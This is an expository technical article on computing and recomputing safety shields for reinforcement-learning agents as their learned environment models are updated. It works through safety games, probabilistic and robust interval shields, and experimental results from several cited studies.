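# Recomputing safety shields as the learned environment model is updated

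## What is a shield, and why does a learned model force it to be recomputed?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. Training usually runs in episodes, in which the agent starts from an initial state and acts for some number of steps before the environment resets. Over many episodes the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. It makes mistakes as it learns, and on a drone or in a chemical plant some mistakes are unacceptable even during training.

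A shield rules out those mistakes in advance by mapping each state to the actions the agent may take there. An algorithm computes this map from a model of the environment and a safety requirement. Shields come from research on reactive systems, which are programs that run indefinitely and respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to learning agents. Its shield either gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards.

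The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It assigns a probability to each possible next state, and this probability depends only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. In a south-west wind, the action "north" moves the drone one cell north with probability p and one cell north-east, possibly into a building, with probability 1 − p.

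A safety requirement is a condition that something bad never happens. In the simplest case, it is a list of unsafe states to avoid. Requirements that depend on earlier events ("once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds") can be written the same way by including the relevant history in the state.

### The safety game

If no risk is acceptable, the exact probabilities of successor states don't matter, only whether they are possible, because even a one-in-a-million successor could lead to a crash. The MDP then becomes a safety game in which the agent picks an action, an adversary picks any of the possible successors, and the agent loses if the play ever reaches an unsafe state.

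A shield must forbid actions that could make an unsafe state unavoidable later, as well as those that can lead straight into one. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The inflow is at most two litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because six more litres could flow in before the valve is allowed to close again.

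So the algorithm has to look ahead, and it does this by deleting states. Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not unsafe. Given Wᵢ, form the next set by this rule:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have at least one action whose possible successors all lie in Wᵢ.

The passes repeat until one deletes nothing, which must happen because there are finitely many states. The remaining set W is the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever whatever the adversary does. Every state in W has an action that cannot lead out of W, so an agent that keeps choosing such actions never crashes. In a deleted state, every action gives the adversary a way into a state that was unsafe or already deleted, so the adversary can force a crash in finitely many steps by working back through the passes.

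In each state of W, the shield permits exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in W. This shield is safe and blocks no action unnecessarily. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for any action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking the action would leave a real chance of violating the requirement whatever the agent did next.

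A careful implementation avoids scanning all the states on every pass. Colcombet and colleagues (2021), in *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games*, describe a version that keeps a queue of states awaiting deletion and a counter for each state where the agent moves. Here the counter holds the number of actions that still look safe. Deleting a state makes every action that might lead to it unsafe. Each action that becomes unsafe lowers its state's counter by one, and a state whose counter reaches zero joins the queue. The running time is linear in the size of the game. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound from the adversary's side, where finding the states from which a player can force a visit to a given set takes O(m) time in a game with m edges.

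### Five states and two updates

A toy model with four ordinary states (A, B, C and D) and a crash state (X) illustrates the effect of an update.

- In A, "stay" leads to A and "go" leads to B.
- In B, "back" leads to A and "go" leads to C.
- In C, "hold" leads to C, and "go" leads to D or X.
- In D, "stay" leads to D.

The deletion procedure starts from A, B, C and D. In C, "go" might end in X, which lowers C's counter from two to one, but "hold" is still safe. The procedure therefore deletes no states, the winning region is {A, B, C, D}, and the shield permits only "hold" in C. The agent can wait in C indefinitely but can never move on to D.

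Now suppose this model was learned from incomplete data. Later the agent, or another machine of the same type, slips while holding in C and ends up in X. In the corrected model, "hold" leads to either C or X. Both of C's actions are now unsafe, so C's counter reaches zero and C is deleted. That makes "go" unsafe in B. B stays because "back" still leads to A, and the deletions stop there. If B had lacked "back", it would have been deleted too, and "go" would have become unsafe in A.

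In the later update, new data rule out X as a result of "go" in C, so the action now leads only to D. This puts C back in the winning region, and the shield allows "go" in B again.

| State | Original model | After the slip | After data rule out X for "go" in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay, go | stay, go | stay, go |
| B | back, go | back | back, go |
| C | hold | nothing | go |
| D | stay | stay | stay |

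The winning region is the same in the first and last columns, but C's permitted action has changed from "hold" to "go". Restoring the original shield because the regions match would permit "hold" in C, which can now lead to a crash. The permitted-action sets therefore have to be recomputed even when the winning region is unchanged.

Failing to recompute the shield also causes a different problem after each update. Using the original shield after the slip is dangerous because it sends the agent into C and keeps it there, where it could slip again at every step. Using the middle shield after the later data arrive is safe but needlessly restrictive, because it bars the agent from D, which may be where the reward is.

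In the original construction, Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield upfront and guarantee safety only in environments that conform to the model. They count any observed departure from the model as a win for the agent, because the agent only has to behave correctly where the model holds. When they simplify the water-tank game, they merge all such departures into one "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. A shield computed from that game permits every action after a departure, so it stops restricting the agent once the model has proved wrong.

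### Probabilities and tolerated risk

The safety game is often too strict to be useful. If every motor has a tiny probability of failing, the adversary can always make one fail at the worst moment, and the winning region may be empty. A probabilistic shield allows a little risk. It permits an action if the agent, by acting as safely as possible afterwards, can keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a horizon of h steps at or below a tolerated risk θ.

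The computation again works backwards. Write r(s, k) for the smallest achievable probability of a crash within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 if s is safe and k = 0. Otherwise

r(s, k) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′, k − 1),

where the sum runs over the successors s′. The risk of taking a in s is the same sum with k = h, without the minimum, and the shield permits a if that risk is at most θ. Könighofer and colleagues put the running time as linear in the number of states, actions and steps of the horizon.

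In the toy model after the slip, suppose "hold" in C crashes with probability 0.02 and "go" in C with probability 0.1, and let h = 3 and θ = 0.05. From B, "go" uses one step, and holding in C for the other two carries a risk of 1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04, so the shield permits "go". Once the agent is in C, the three-step horizon restarts. Three steps that begin with "hold" carry a risk of about 0.059 and "go" carries 0.1, so both exceed the limit. The shield has let the agent enter a state where it permits no action, even though the model was not updated. Implementations therefore add a fallback, usually the least risky action available.

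The lack of memory causes another problem. Könighofer and colleagues describe an MDP in which a risky action is acceptable once but not repeatedly. Since the shield ignores risks already taken, it permits the action at every step, and an agent that always takes it exceeds the overall limit. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield, however defined, can guarantee the overall bound and also leave every safe policy alone. Suppose an agent is sent to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the requirement allows a crash probability of 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states meets the requirement. A shield that never interferes with such policies has to allow the fatal action in both states, so it also allows a policy that takes the fatal action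 in both and is certain to crash. In a safety game, a shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. So even when the model is perfect, "the shield is correct" is a weaker statement for probabilistic shields than for safety games.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shielding methods typically assume knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics, which users seldom have. Their experiments show that a shield built from a learned model can violate the safety requirement if the model's estimated probabilities are treated as exact.

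An interval MDP keeps the uncertainty visible. It gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the bounds from counts. They choose an error probability δ for the whole model and divide it by the number of transitions to get a smaller δ′ for each one. If the data contain N tries of an action in a state, every estimated probability for that action gets a margin of

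η = √( ln(2/δ′) / (2N) )

on either side, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities then lie within their intervals at once. The method assumes that the list of possible successors is already known, so a slip that nobody had listed would escape it.

One can compute two shields from an interval MDP. A robust shield assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and an optimistic shield assumes the best. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an action that leads to a critical state with a probability between 10% and 30%, where the application tolerates 20%. The robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one permits it. As Hamel-De le Court and colleagues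 note, the robust case is again a game, but the adversary now picks probabilities instead of successors. Galesloot and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the robust shield permits also respects the tolerated risk in the true environment. (Their requirement is to reach a target before any unsafe state, but the argument is the same.) This guarantee applies only to a single shield computed from a single dataset.

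In the toy model, only the two actions in C have uncertain outcomes, with two successors each, so dividing δ = 0.1 by four gives δ′ = 0.025. Suppose 2% of all tries of "go" in C end in a crash. After 100 tries the margin is about 0.15. After 1,000 it is about 0.047, and the worst-case risk of 0.067 still exceeds θ = 0.05. The upper bound falls to 0.05 after roughly 2,435 tries, and the robust shield then permits "go" in C, and so also in B. A shield can therefore go out of date just because more data has arrived, even if the estimated risk is still 2%. Those 2,435 tries would include about 49 crashes. The tries would have to come from a simulator, old logs or exploration outside the shield, because the robust shield blocks "go" in C until the bound is low enough.

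### Three demands in conflict

Much of current practice computes the shield only once, which avoids the problem. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training and stores the results, because the calculation can be intensive. The paper's sample shield uses a horizon of 15 steps and a tolerated risk of 0.05. Changing the tolerated risk later takes little computation, since the stored risks only have to be compared with a new threshold. Changing the model makes the stored risks obsolete, so the shield must be resynthesized, meaning computed again, either from scratch or by reusing parts of the earlier result.

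When the model changes throughout training, the shield should be kept current, for the reasons the toy model shows, but recomputing it should not take too much computation. Even a linear-time algorithm can be slow on a large MDP, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that the MDP of a realistic environment may be very large even after the modeller has removed every feature irrelevant to safety. In the learning system of Brorholt and colleagues, which recomputes its shield at fixed intervals, re-estimating the model and updating the shield are the most computationally demanding operations.

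The remaining requirement, an unbroken guarantee, is harder to meet when the shield is recomputed often. Each new set of intervals may miss the true probabilities, so a 10% error probability for one shield is not automatically a 10% error probability for a hundred of them. Recomputing the shield can also disrupt learning. The standard argument that a shielded agent still converges to a good policy treats the shield and the environment together as one fixed MDP, and Könighofer and colleagues state that this works only as long as the shield's restrictions do not change. In three of the five environments Brorholt and colleagues tested, the agent's reward dropped for a while after shield updates. The first update typically changed the shield most, because the initial shield, computed without data, classified almost every action as unsafe.

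The timing of the switch to the new shield also matters. Switching between episodes is fairly harmless, provided the initial state is still in the winning region. During an episode, the agent may be in any state the old shield allowed it to reach. It may even be in C when the slip is discovered, and the new shield permits no action there.

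## How do existing systems rebuild the shield while the agent learns?

Systems that rebuild a shield during training all run some version of the same loop. The agent acts under the current shield, and the system records the transitions, re-estimates the environment model from them and computes a new shield. The systems differ in how much of the model the designers supply in advance. Brorholt and colleagues list the possible successors of every action and let the system learn only the probabilities. In the toy model, the list for "hold" in C would include X from the start, and the system would have to learn how often the agent slips.

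They also assume that the environment stays the same throughout training and that every episode begins in the initial state. Without a simulator that can jump to any state, the agent can learn about a dangerous place only by going there. The method therefore aims to limit crashes during training, as well as to produce a safe final policy and achieve a high reward.

### From counts to a shield

The system keeps a counter D(s, a, s′) for every listed transition, with all counters at zero before training. It then repeats three operations:

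1. At the start of every u-th episode, an estimator turns the counters into a model.
2. PRISM, a model checker (a program that calculates how likely given events are in a probabilistic model), computes the h-step risk of every action in every state. The new shield follows from these risks and the tolerated risk θ.
3. The agent plays u episodes under this shield. After each step, the system adds one to the matching counter and updates the agent's policy.

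By default, u is 1,000 episodes, h is 100 steps and θ is 0.05. The system computes the initial shield before the agent acts, so that shield is based entirely on the estimator's starting assumptions.

Brorholt and colleagues compare three estimators. The MAP estimator (maximum a posteriori) produces one probability per transition:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (D(s, a, s′) + w − 1) / (D(s, a) + k(w − 1)),

where D(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried a in s, and k is the number of possible successors. They set w to 10, which has the same effect as pretending that the agent has already seen each successor nine times.

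The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator puts a Hoeffding margin around each estimate, as Galesloot and colleagues do, with an error probability of 0.1 for the whole model. It keeps every listed transition's lower bound slightly above zero, so new data never removes a successor from the model.

The LUI estimator (linearly updating intervals) starts from a prior interval for each transition and moves both ends towards the data:

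new bound = (n · old bound + D(s, a, s′)) / (n + D(s, a)).

The number n sets how much weight the estimator gives its prior. It is 10 when the observed frequencies fall within the current bounds and 5 when they do not, because a lower value lets the data correct a mistaken prior faster. These intervals have no stated probability of containing the true probability. All three estimators converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action, but only PAC offers a guarantee after a finite number of tries.

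The toy model shows the difference. Suppose again that "go" in C crashes in 2% of tries, that the LUI interval initially runs from about 0 to 1, and that each estimator processes all the data in one update. The estimated crash probabilities are below, with the PAC margin computed for the model's four uncertain transitions.

| Tries of "go" in C | Crashes | MAP | LUI | PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
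| 100 | 2 | 0.093 | 0.018 to 0.109 | 0 to 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.028 | 0.020 to 0.030 | 0 to 0.067 |

With a tolerated risk of 0.05, a shield built from MAP estimates would permit "go" after about 270 tries, and a robust shield built from LUI intervals would permit it after about 320. The robust PAC shield needs the 2,435 tries calculated earlier, and would need about 6,800 in a larger model with 10,000 uncertain transitions.

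Some of that conservatism comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the small variance of rare events. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution. For two crashes in 100 tries, at the same error probability per transition, the upper bound on the crash probability would be about 0.08 instead of 0.17. For 20 crashes in 1,000 tries, it would be about 0.03, low enough for a robust shield to permit the action.

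Brorholt and colleagues use LUI intervals with a robust shield by default. The probability that these intervals miss the true values is unknown, so the default shield looks cautious but has no statistical guarantee.

### Why exploration ignores the shield

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state, an estimate of the long-run reward for taking it. After a step from s to s′ with reward R, the update is

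Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 · (R + 0.9 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the new state. The factor 0.9 discounts later rewards, and 0.1 is the learning rate. On most steps the agent takes the permitted action with the highest value. With a probability of 5%, however, it picks at random from all actions, including those that the shield blocks.

This is a hole in the safety mechanism, but without it the system would get no data on the actions it blocks. A robust shield blocks some actions because they are known to be risky and others because the agent has hardly tried them. If the agent never takes a blocked action, the interval for that action stays wide, and the next shield blocks it again, perhaps for the rest of training.

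Brorholt and colleagues also tested restricting the random steps to actions the shield permitted. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions. In some environments this hardly affected the reward, because the first route was good enough. In two others, a maze-like task with a predator and a flight around a gravity well, the restriction kept the agent from finding better routes.

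The shield cannot guarantee anything during training because random choices bypass it. In an episode of 100 steps, the chance that the agent makes no random choice is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A random choice may be an action the shield permits, and an action it would block may turn out well, but some crashes will come from these random choices.

Data about blocked actions also arrive slowly. C has two actions in the toy model, so the agent tries a blocked "go" on only 2.5% of its steps there. Collecting 320 tries takes roughly 13,000 steps in C, and collecting 2,435 takes about 97,000. The paper suggests replacing the uniform choice with one biased towards little-explored states and actions, but leaves this for later work.

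### Results in five environments

The experiments cover 21 configurations of the method, each repeated 100 times, in five environments:

- In *aircraft* (1,665 states), a plane has to keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In *antlion* (400 states), an ant walks around a stationary predator to reach a goal and may slip towards the predator, more often the closer it gets.
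- In *sinkholes* (400 states), the agent can choose among several goals with different rewards and has to avoid holes on the way.
- In *crossroads* (202 states), it picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.
- In *gravity* (2,000 states), it collects checkpoints around a gravity well, and the later ones are riskier.

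One baseline is an unshielded Q-learning agent that receives a penalty for each violation. The other is an "oracle" whose shield is computed from the true probabilities. After training, Brorholt and colleagues measured each policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and used PRISM to calculate how likely the policy was to produce an unsafe episode.

The methods differ most clearly in the gravity environment. Without a shield, the final policy earned an average reward of 30.35 and crashed in 99.2% of episodes. It kept crashing despite the penalty because the checkpoints added more reward than the crashes took away. (The reported rewards exclude the penalty.) The oracle earned 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes, and the adaptive shield in its default setting earned 8.27 with 4.0%. The adaptive shield was therefore about as safe as the oracle, but the agent earned less than half as much reward because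 the probabilities were unknown.

During training, too, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as the oracle did in most environments. The final policies were unsafe in 4.4% of episodes in antlion, 3.7% in sinkholes and none in crossroads. In aircraft the figure was 8.3%, above the tolerated 5% even though the horizon covers the whole 20-step episode. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, and the shield seldom found an action that met the limit.

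A robust shield does not necessarily lead to a safer policy than an optimistic one, as the aircraft example shows. The agent finds a mediocre route early and keeps using it, which narrows the intervals along that route. The route then looks safer than rarely visited states, so the robust shield keeps the agent on it. An unexplored route might be safer, but its wide intervals make it look riskier. An optimistic shield lets the agent try such a route until experience shows that it is unsafe.

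Brorholt and colleagues found that the average difference between the estimated and true probabilities, taken over all states and actions, fell most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes, and changed little afterwards. The agent keeps gathering data about the transitions its policy uses, but these are a small fraction of all transitions, so they have little effect on the average. Precise estimates aren't needed for transitions the policy never uses. Only the robust PAC shield sometimes lacked sufficiently precise estimates for the transitions that mattered.

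In antlion, the agent using the MAP estimator almost never left the area around its starting point over 10,000 episodes, while agents with robust LUI and PAC shields found narrow paths to the goal. This is surprising because MAP needs the fewest tries in the toy model, which would suggest the opposite result.

The initial shields may explain it, though the experiments don't test this. When no action meets the limit, the system permits every action that is nearly as safe as the safest one. If the intervals start out very wide, every action in antlion appears almost certain to kill the agent in the worst case, so the shield permits them all and the agent can move freely for 1,000 episodes. MAP instead starts with equal probabilities for all successors. This gives some actions a clearly lower risk than others, and the shield may permit only those that keep the agent far from the predator.

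### How far ahead the shield looks

In two of the environments, the horizon mattered as much as anything else. The table shows the robust LUI shield with horizons from 6 to 200 steps.

| Horizon h | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
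| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In crossroads, every horizon up to 75 gave the same result as having no shield. The agent took the lucrative road and ended up in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes. Most of the danger presumably lies near the end of the 100 steps. If the risk were spread evenly, about 6% of episodes would become unsafe within the first 12 steps, and a horizon of 12 would be enough to block the road. By the time the danger falls within a shorter horizon, the agent has already chosen its road and can't leave it. More data would not help, because even with a perfect model, the shield would miss danger beyond its horizon.

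In Gravity, by contrast, lengthening the horizon gradually makes the agent safer but lowers its reward. Part of the lost reward probably comes from the width of the intervals, because a long horizon requires much more precise estimates than a short one. Overestimating the crash probability by only 0.0005 per step uses up almost the whole 5% allowance over 100 steps. The oracle doesn't have this problem, and it earned about as much reward as the adaptive shield at a horizon of 50, with a third of the risk.

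The frequency of updates affected the results as well, but no single value of u was best in all five environments.

### Learning the states as well as the probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues know every state and its possible successors beforehand. Two systems from 2022 work without this information by using automata learning, which infers a state machine from recorded sequences of actions and observations.

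Tappler, Pranger and colleagues built one such system in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022). The agent first explores without a model and records its episodes. The IOALERGIA algorithm arranges these episodes in a tree, where each node represents one history and stores counts of what followed it. It then merges nodes whose continuations are statistically similar. The result is an abstract MDP that covers only the safety-relevant part of the environment. The system uses this MDP to compute a probabilistic shield in the usual way. It rebuilds both the MDP and the shield every 1,000 episodes, for 30 rounds.

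Random exploratory steps must also obey the shield, unlike in the newer system. To avoid the resulting shortage of data, Tappler and colleagues treat untried actions as harmless during training. The agent can therefore try any new action, and the shield blocks an action only after the recordings show that it is dangerous. They tested the method with a Q-learning agent on 24 gridworlds with slippery ground. As the agent explored more, the learned models improved and the shields prevented many violations. The method cannot guarantee safety, because it needs examples of danger before it can recognise any, and the merging step may combine two histories whose differences do not yet appear in the data.

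*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a safety game instead of probabilities. Its algorithm, a variant of RPNI, learns a Mealy machine, which is a state machine that produces an output for every input. Each input combines the agent's action with the environment's response. The algorithm also starts from a tree of histories and merges nodes, but it only checks that the merged machine still reproduces every recorded output.

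Merging states allows the shield to block a mistake the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose a robot hits a wall after moving east twice from its starting position. If the algorithm merges the starting position with the position reached by going north and then south, the learned model also predicts a collision after "north, south, east, east", although the robot has never tried that sequence.

The original RPNI algorithm merges two nodes unless the data contains evidence that they differ. Early on there is little data, so it merges too many nodes, and a shield built from the resulting machine would block many harmless actions. Waga and colleagues instead let two nodes merge only if the recordings contain a common continuation from both that is longer than a threshold. The threshold is high (at most 5) while episodes are short and falls as they get longer, so merging is cautious at first.

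Waga and colleagues also change the game used to build the shield. A learned machine has gaps wherever the agent hasn't tried an action, and the standard construction would block these actions because they have no safe successor. In the changed game, every missing transition leads to an extra state that counts as safe. An action stays blocked if the recordings show that even one of the environment's responses to it leads to a violation. The system regularly repeats the learning and synthesis during training.

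The experiments covered seven benchmarks with 30 training runs for each method. On all seven, the shielded agent had fewer undesired episodes than both an unshielded agent and an earlier method called safe padding. In a car-racing game, where the undesired event was leaving the road and spinning indefinitely, the average fell 77%, from 180 episodes to about 41. In a small gridworld shared with a randomly moving robot, it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623.

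The final policies were mostly as good or better. In a taxi task, the share of test episodes without undesired behaviour rose from 57% to 100%, and in car racing the mean reward rose from 376 to 622. In the gridworld, however, the reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07 and the share of safe episodes from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues think the merging caused this, since it can also block useful exploration that resembles a past mistake. The extra computing time was highest in a self-driving task, at 153.7 minutes.

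Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned machine includes all behaviour of the true system and predicts its outputs correctly. Classical theory guarantees that RPNI learns such a machine from a sufficiently rich set of recordings, but a shielded agent may never collect that set, because the shield keeps it away from part of the environment. They argue that safety still holds in the limit if the agent eventually explores all the actions left to it and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. This argument does not establish that the shield is safe at any particular moment in training. The method also requires the system to be deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's response are fixed, and they removed other sources of randomness from their benchmarks.

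### Traffic lights and a world that changes

All of these systems treat the environment as fixed, so old data never become outdated. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) addresses an environment that changes while the shield is in use. Its shield monitors a traffic-light controller and can override the controller's choice of which direction gets green.

The state of a junction consists of the number of cars waiting on each of its four roads and the controller's current command. The system estimates the transition probabilities from counts, but it multiplies the old counts by a factor λ before adding each new observation:

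αⱼ ← λαⱼ + 1 for the successor that occurred, and αⱼ ← λαⱼ for all the others.

The estimated probability of a successor is its share of the total. With λ = 0.3, the value used in the main experiments, the total settles at about 1.4 observations, and the latest observation alone accounts for 70% of the estimate. This short memory lets the model adjust to a traffic jam within a few observations, but it also keeps the estimates from converging. Pranger and colleagues found only minor differences when they varied λ.

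Queues can grow without limit, so the system treats all queue lengths at or above a cut-off as the same. The cut-off is initially three cars per road, and if a longer queue has appeared since the last update, it rises to match that queue. The first update comes after 1,000 simulated seconds and later ones every 500. Each time, the system builds a new finite MDP, computes a new shield and starts using it immediately while the traffic keeps flowing.

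In the first experiment, a change after 500 seconds put 65% of arriving cars on one road. The unshielded controller, which gave each direction a fixed 20 seconds, let long queues form. The shields cut the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. When overriding the controller carried a high penalty, however, the shield hardly intervened at first. With cut-offs of three, the model cannot represent an imbalance of more than three cars between the two directions, so an intervention with a penalty of 9 is rarely worthwhile. The model could represent how bad the jam was only after several updates had raised the cut-offs. Shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki achieved similar reductions when a blocked highway sent its traffic through side streets.

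The computation took 0.06 seconds with a cut-off of 4 and 15.5 seconds with a cut-off of 30, both fast enough for an update every 500 seconds. An earlier method treated the controller as an adversary instead of estimating its behaviour. It took 632 seconds with a cut-off of 9 and exceeded the 15-minute limit with a cut-off of 10.

Unlike the other shields, the one Pranger and colleagues describe minimises a long-run average of queue imbalance and interventions, and no state is off limits. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a bad event never happens, or even that its probability stays below a stated limit. For physical systems whose dynamics shift, *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adapts the shield to hidden properties such as friction or gravity, which it infers during operation.

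### A different environment after each update

The traffic controller in these experiments followed a fixed schedule, so a new shield had no learning to disrupt. Updates are harder for a learning agent to handle, because each one in effect puts it in a different environment. Brorholt and colleagues observed temporary drops in reward after updates in antlion, sinkholes and gravity, and the reward recovered as the policy adapted to the new shield.

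Their algorithm keeps the same table of Q-values whenever the shield changes, so the agent starts under each new shield with values learned under the old one. In the toy model, suppose that only D gives a reward, and that the old shield permits "go" in C but the new one permits only "hold". The agent has learned to value C, so it keeps going there even though it can now only hold.

How long this lasts depends on which actions the maximum in the Q-learning update covers. If it covers only permitted actions, each unrewarded "hold" lowers the value of holding by 1%, because the discount removes a tenth of the value and the learning rate applies a tenth of that reduction. The value falls by 90% after about 230 such steps. If the maximum also covers blocked actions, the high value of "go" in C keeps the other values high, and the agent may keep walking to a door it cannot open.

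An update that permits more actions is easier for the agent to adjust to. The unshielded exploratory steps help here too, because the agent has already tried some of the newly permitted actions. It therefore has at least a rough value for those actions and can start using the good ones at once. If exploration had respected the shield, the agent would have only their initial values.

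## When does new data enlarge the permitted actions, and when does it shrink them?

In the toy model, the update after the slip in C removed permitted actions because the original model had omitted a possible successor ("hold" can end in X). The later data on "go" restored some because the model had included an impossible one ("go" cannot end in X). Which of these errors a learned model tends to contain depends on how its designers treat successors that have not yet appeared in the data.

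### Successors nobody has seen yet

One option is to include only observed successors. The successor sets then start out too small and grow as data arrive, so the adversary in the safety game only gains moves, and the winning region can only shrink. In each state of the updated model's winning region, some action keeps the agent inside the region whatever the adversary does. The same action keeps the agent inside under the old model, where the adversary has no additional successors to choose from. The old winning region is the largest set with this property under the old model, so it contains the new one. By the same argument, the old shield permitted every action that the new one permits. An action nobody has tried has no successors in such a model, so the shield permits it by default.

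The automata-learning systems of Tappler and colleagues and of Waga and colleagues both treat untried actions as harmless, so their shields start out permissive. An update can still enlarge the set of permitted actions. When later data separate two histories that the system had wrongly merged, a danger recorded for one no longer counts for the other, and the shield permits more actions.

The other option is to keep every successor that the data have not ruled out. The successor sets then start too large and lose members as data arrive. The argument above applies with the old and new models swapped, so the winning region and the permitted-action sets can only grow. *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for robots and other systems that move through a continuous space. The result assumes a known limit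 L on how fast the outcome of an action can change with the starting position, and known bounds on the noise.

Suppose L is 2, the noise is at most ±0.1, and a robot once drove forward from position 1.2 to position 1.9. From position 1.1, the same action would then lead to somewhere between 1.6 and 2.2 before noise. With noise, the robot could reach 2.3, so the shield has to block the action if there is a wall at 2.0. A second observation, in which the robot drove forward from 1.0 to 1.5, limits the noiseless outcome from 1.1 to between 1.2 and 1.8. Together, the two observations put it between 1.6 and 1.8. The robot then gets no further than 1.9 even with noise, and the shield can permit the action. More observations can only add limits. In the experiment by Sağlam and colleagues, a robot started with dense data from one part of its workspace, and five sparsely sampled rooms joined the winning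 region one after another as data from them came in.

Counts alone cannot provide that certainty. Even if "go" in C has led to D a thousand times, X may still be a rare successor. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that their intervals cannot prove a transition absent, however much data there is. They adopt the common workaround of assuming that every transition that exists has probability at least p_min. Once the lower bounds on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min remains, so there can be no other successor.

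The toy model has five states and two actions, so there are 50 possible transitions, and an overall error probability of 0.1 leaves 0.002 for each. If p_min is 0.01 and "go" always leads to D, it takes 688 tries to rule out X. With a p_min of 0.001, it takes about 6,900. Choosing p_min too high is dangerous. If "go" actually crashes with probability 0.002 but the designers assumed 0.01, there is a 25% chance that none of the 688 tries crashes and the model wrongly rules out X. The next crash would bring X back and shrink the set of permitted actions.

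If the transition graph is known in advance, as it is for Brorholt and colleagues, new data change only the probabilities. The set of permitted actions therefore stays the same, and a shield computed from a safety game never needs recomputing.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested known graphs and graphs learned with p_min on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the requirement, as in the slippery version of Pacman, and the learned graph also needed a minimum amount of data. As the samples increased, the robust shields became less restrictive and the rewards approached those obtained with the true model. Safety stayed above the required level throughout, but with 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, the experiment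 could easily have missed a small violation. Because the results are averages, they also don't rule out that individual actions were withdrawn as data was added, which can happen with ordinary intervals.

### Why a robust shield grows when confidence sets are nested

For probabilities, the counterpart of a shrinking successor set is a shrinking confidence set. Let Pₜ(s, a) be the set of successor distributions that remain possible for action a in state s after update t. The robust shield uses the worst-case risk

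Rₜ(s, k) = min over a of max over p in Pₜ(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · Rₜ(s′, k − 1),

which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe states when k = 0. Suppose the sets are nested, so that Pₜ₊₁(s, a) lies inside Pₜ(s, a) for every state and action. Then Rₜ₊₁(s, k) ≤ Rₜ(s, k) for all s and k.

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the two risks are equal. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1, and take any distribution p in the new set Pₜ₊₁(s, a). Replacing the successors' new risks with their old ones cannot decrease the sum, because the weights p(s′) are not negative. Since p also belongs to the old set, the sum is at most the old maximum. This holds for every p in the new set, so the new maximum is at most the old one. Each action's worst-case risk has therefore stayed the same or fallen, and so has the minimum over actions.

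The update cannot lower the worst-case probability of staying safe. An action whose risk was at most θ therefore still meets the limit, so a robust shield can only gain permitted actions.

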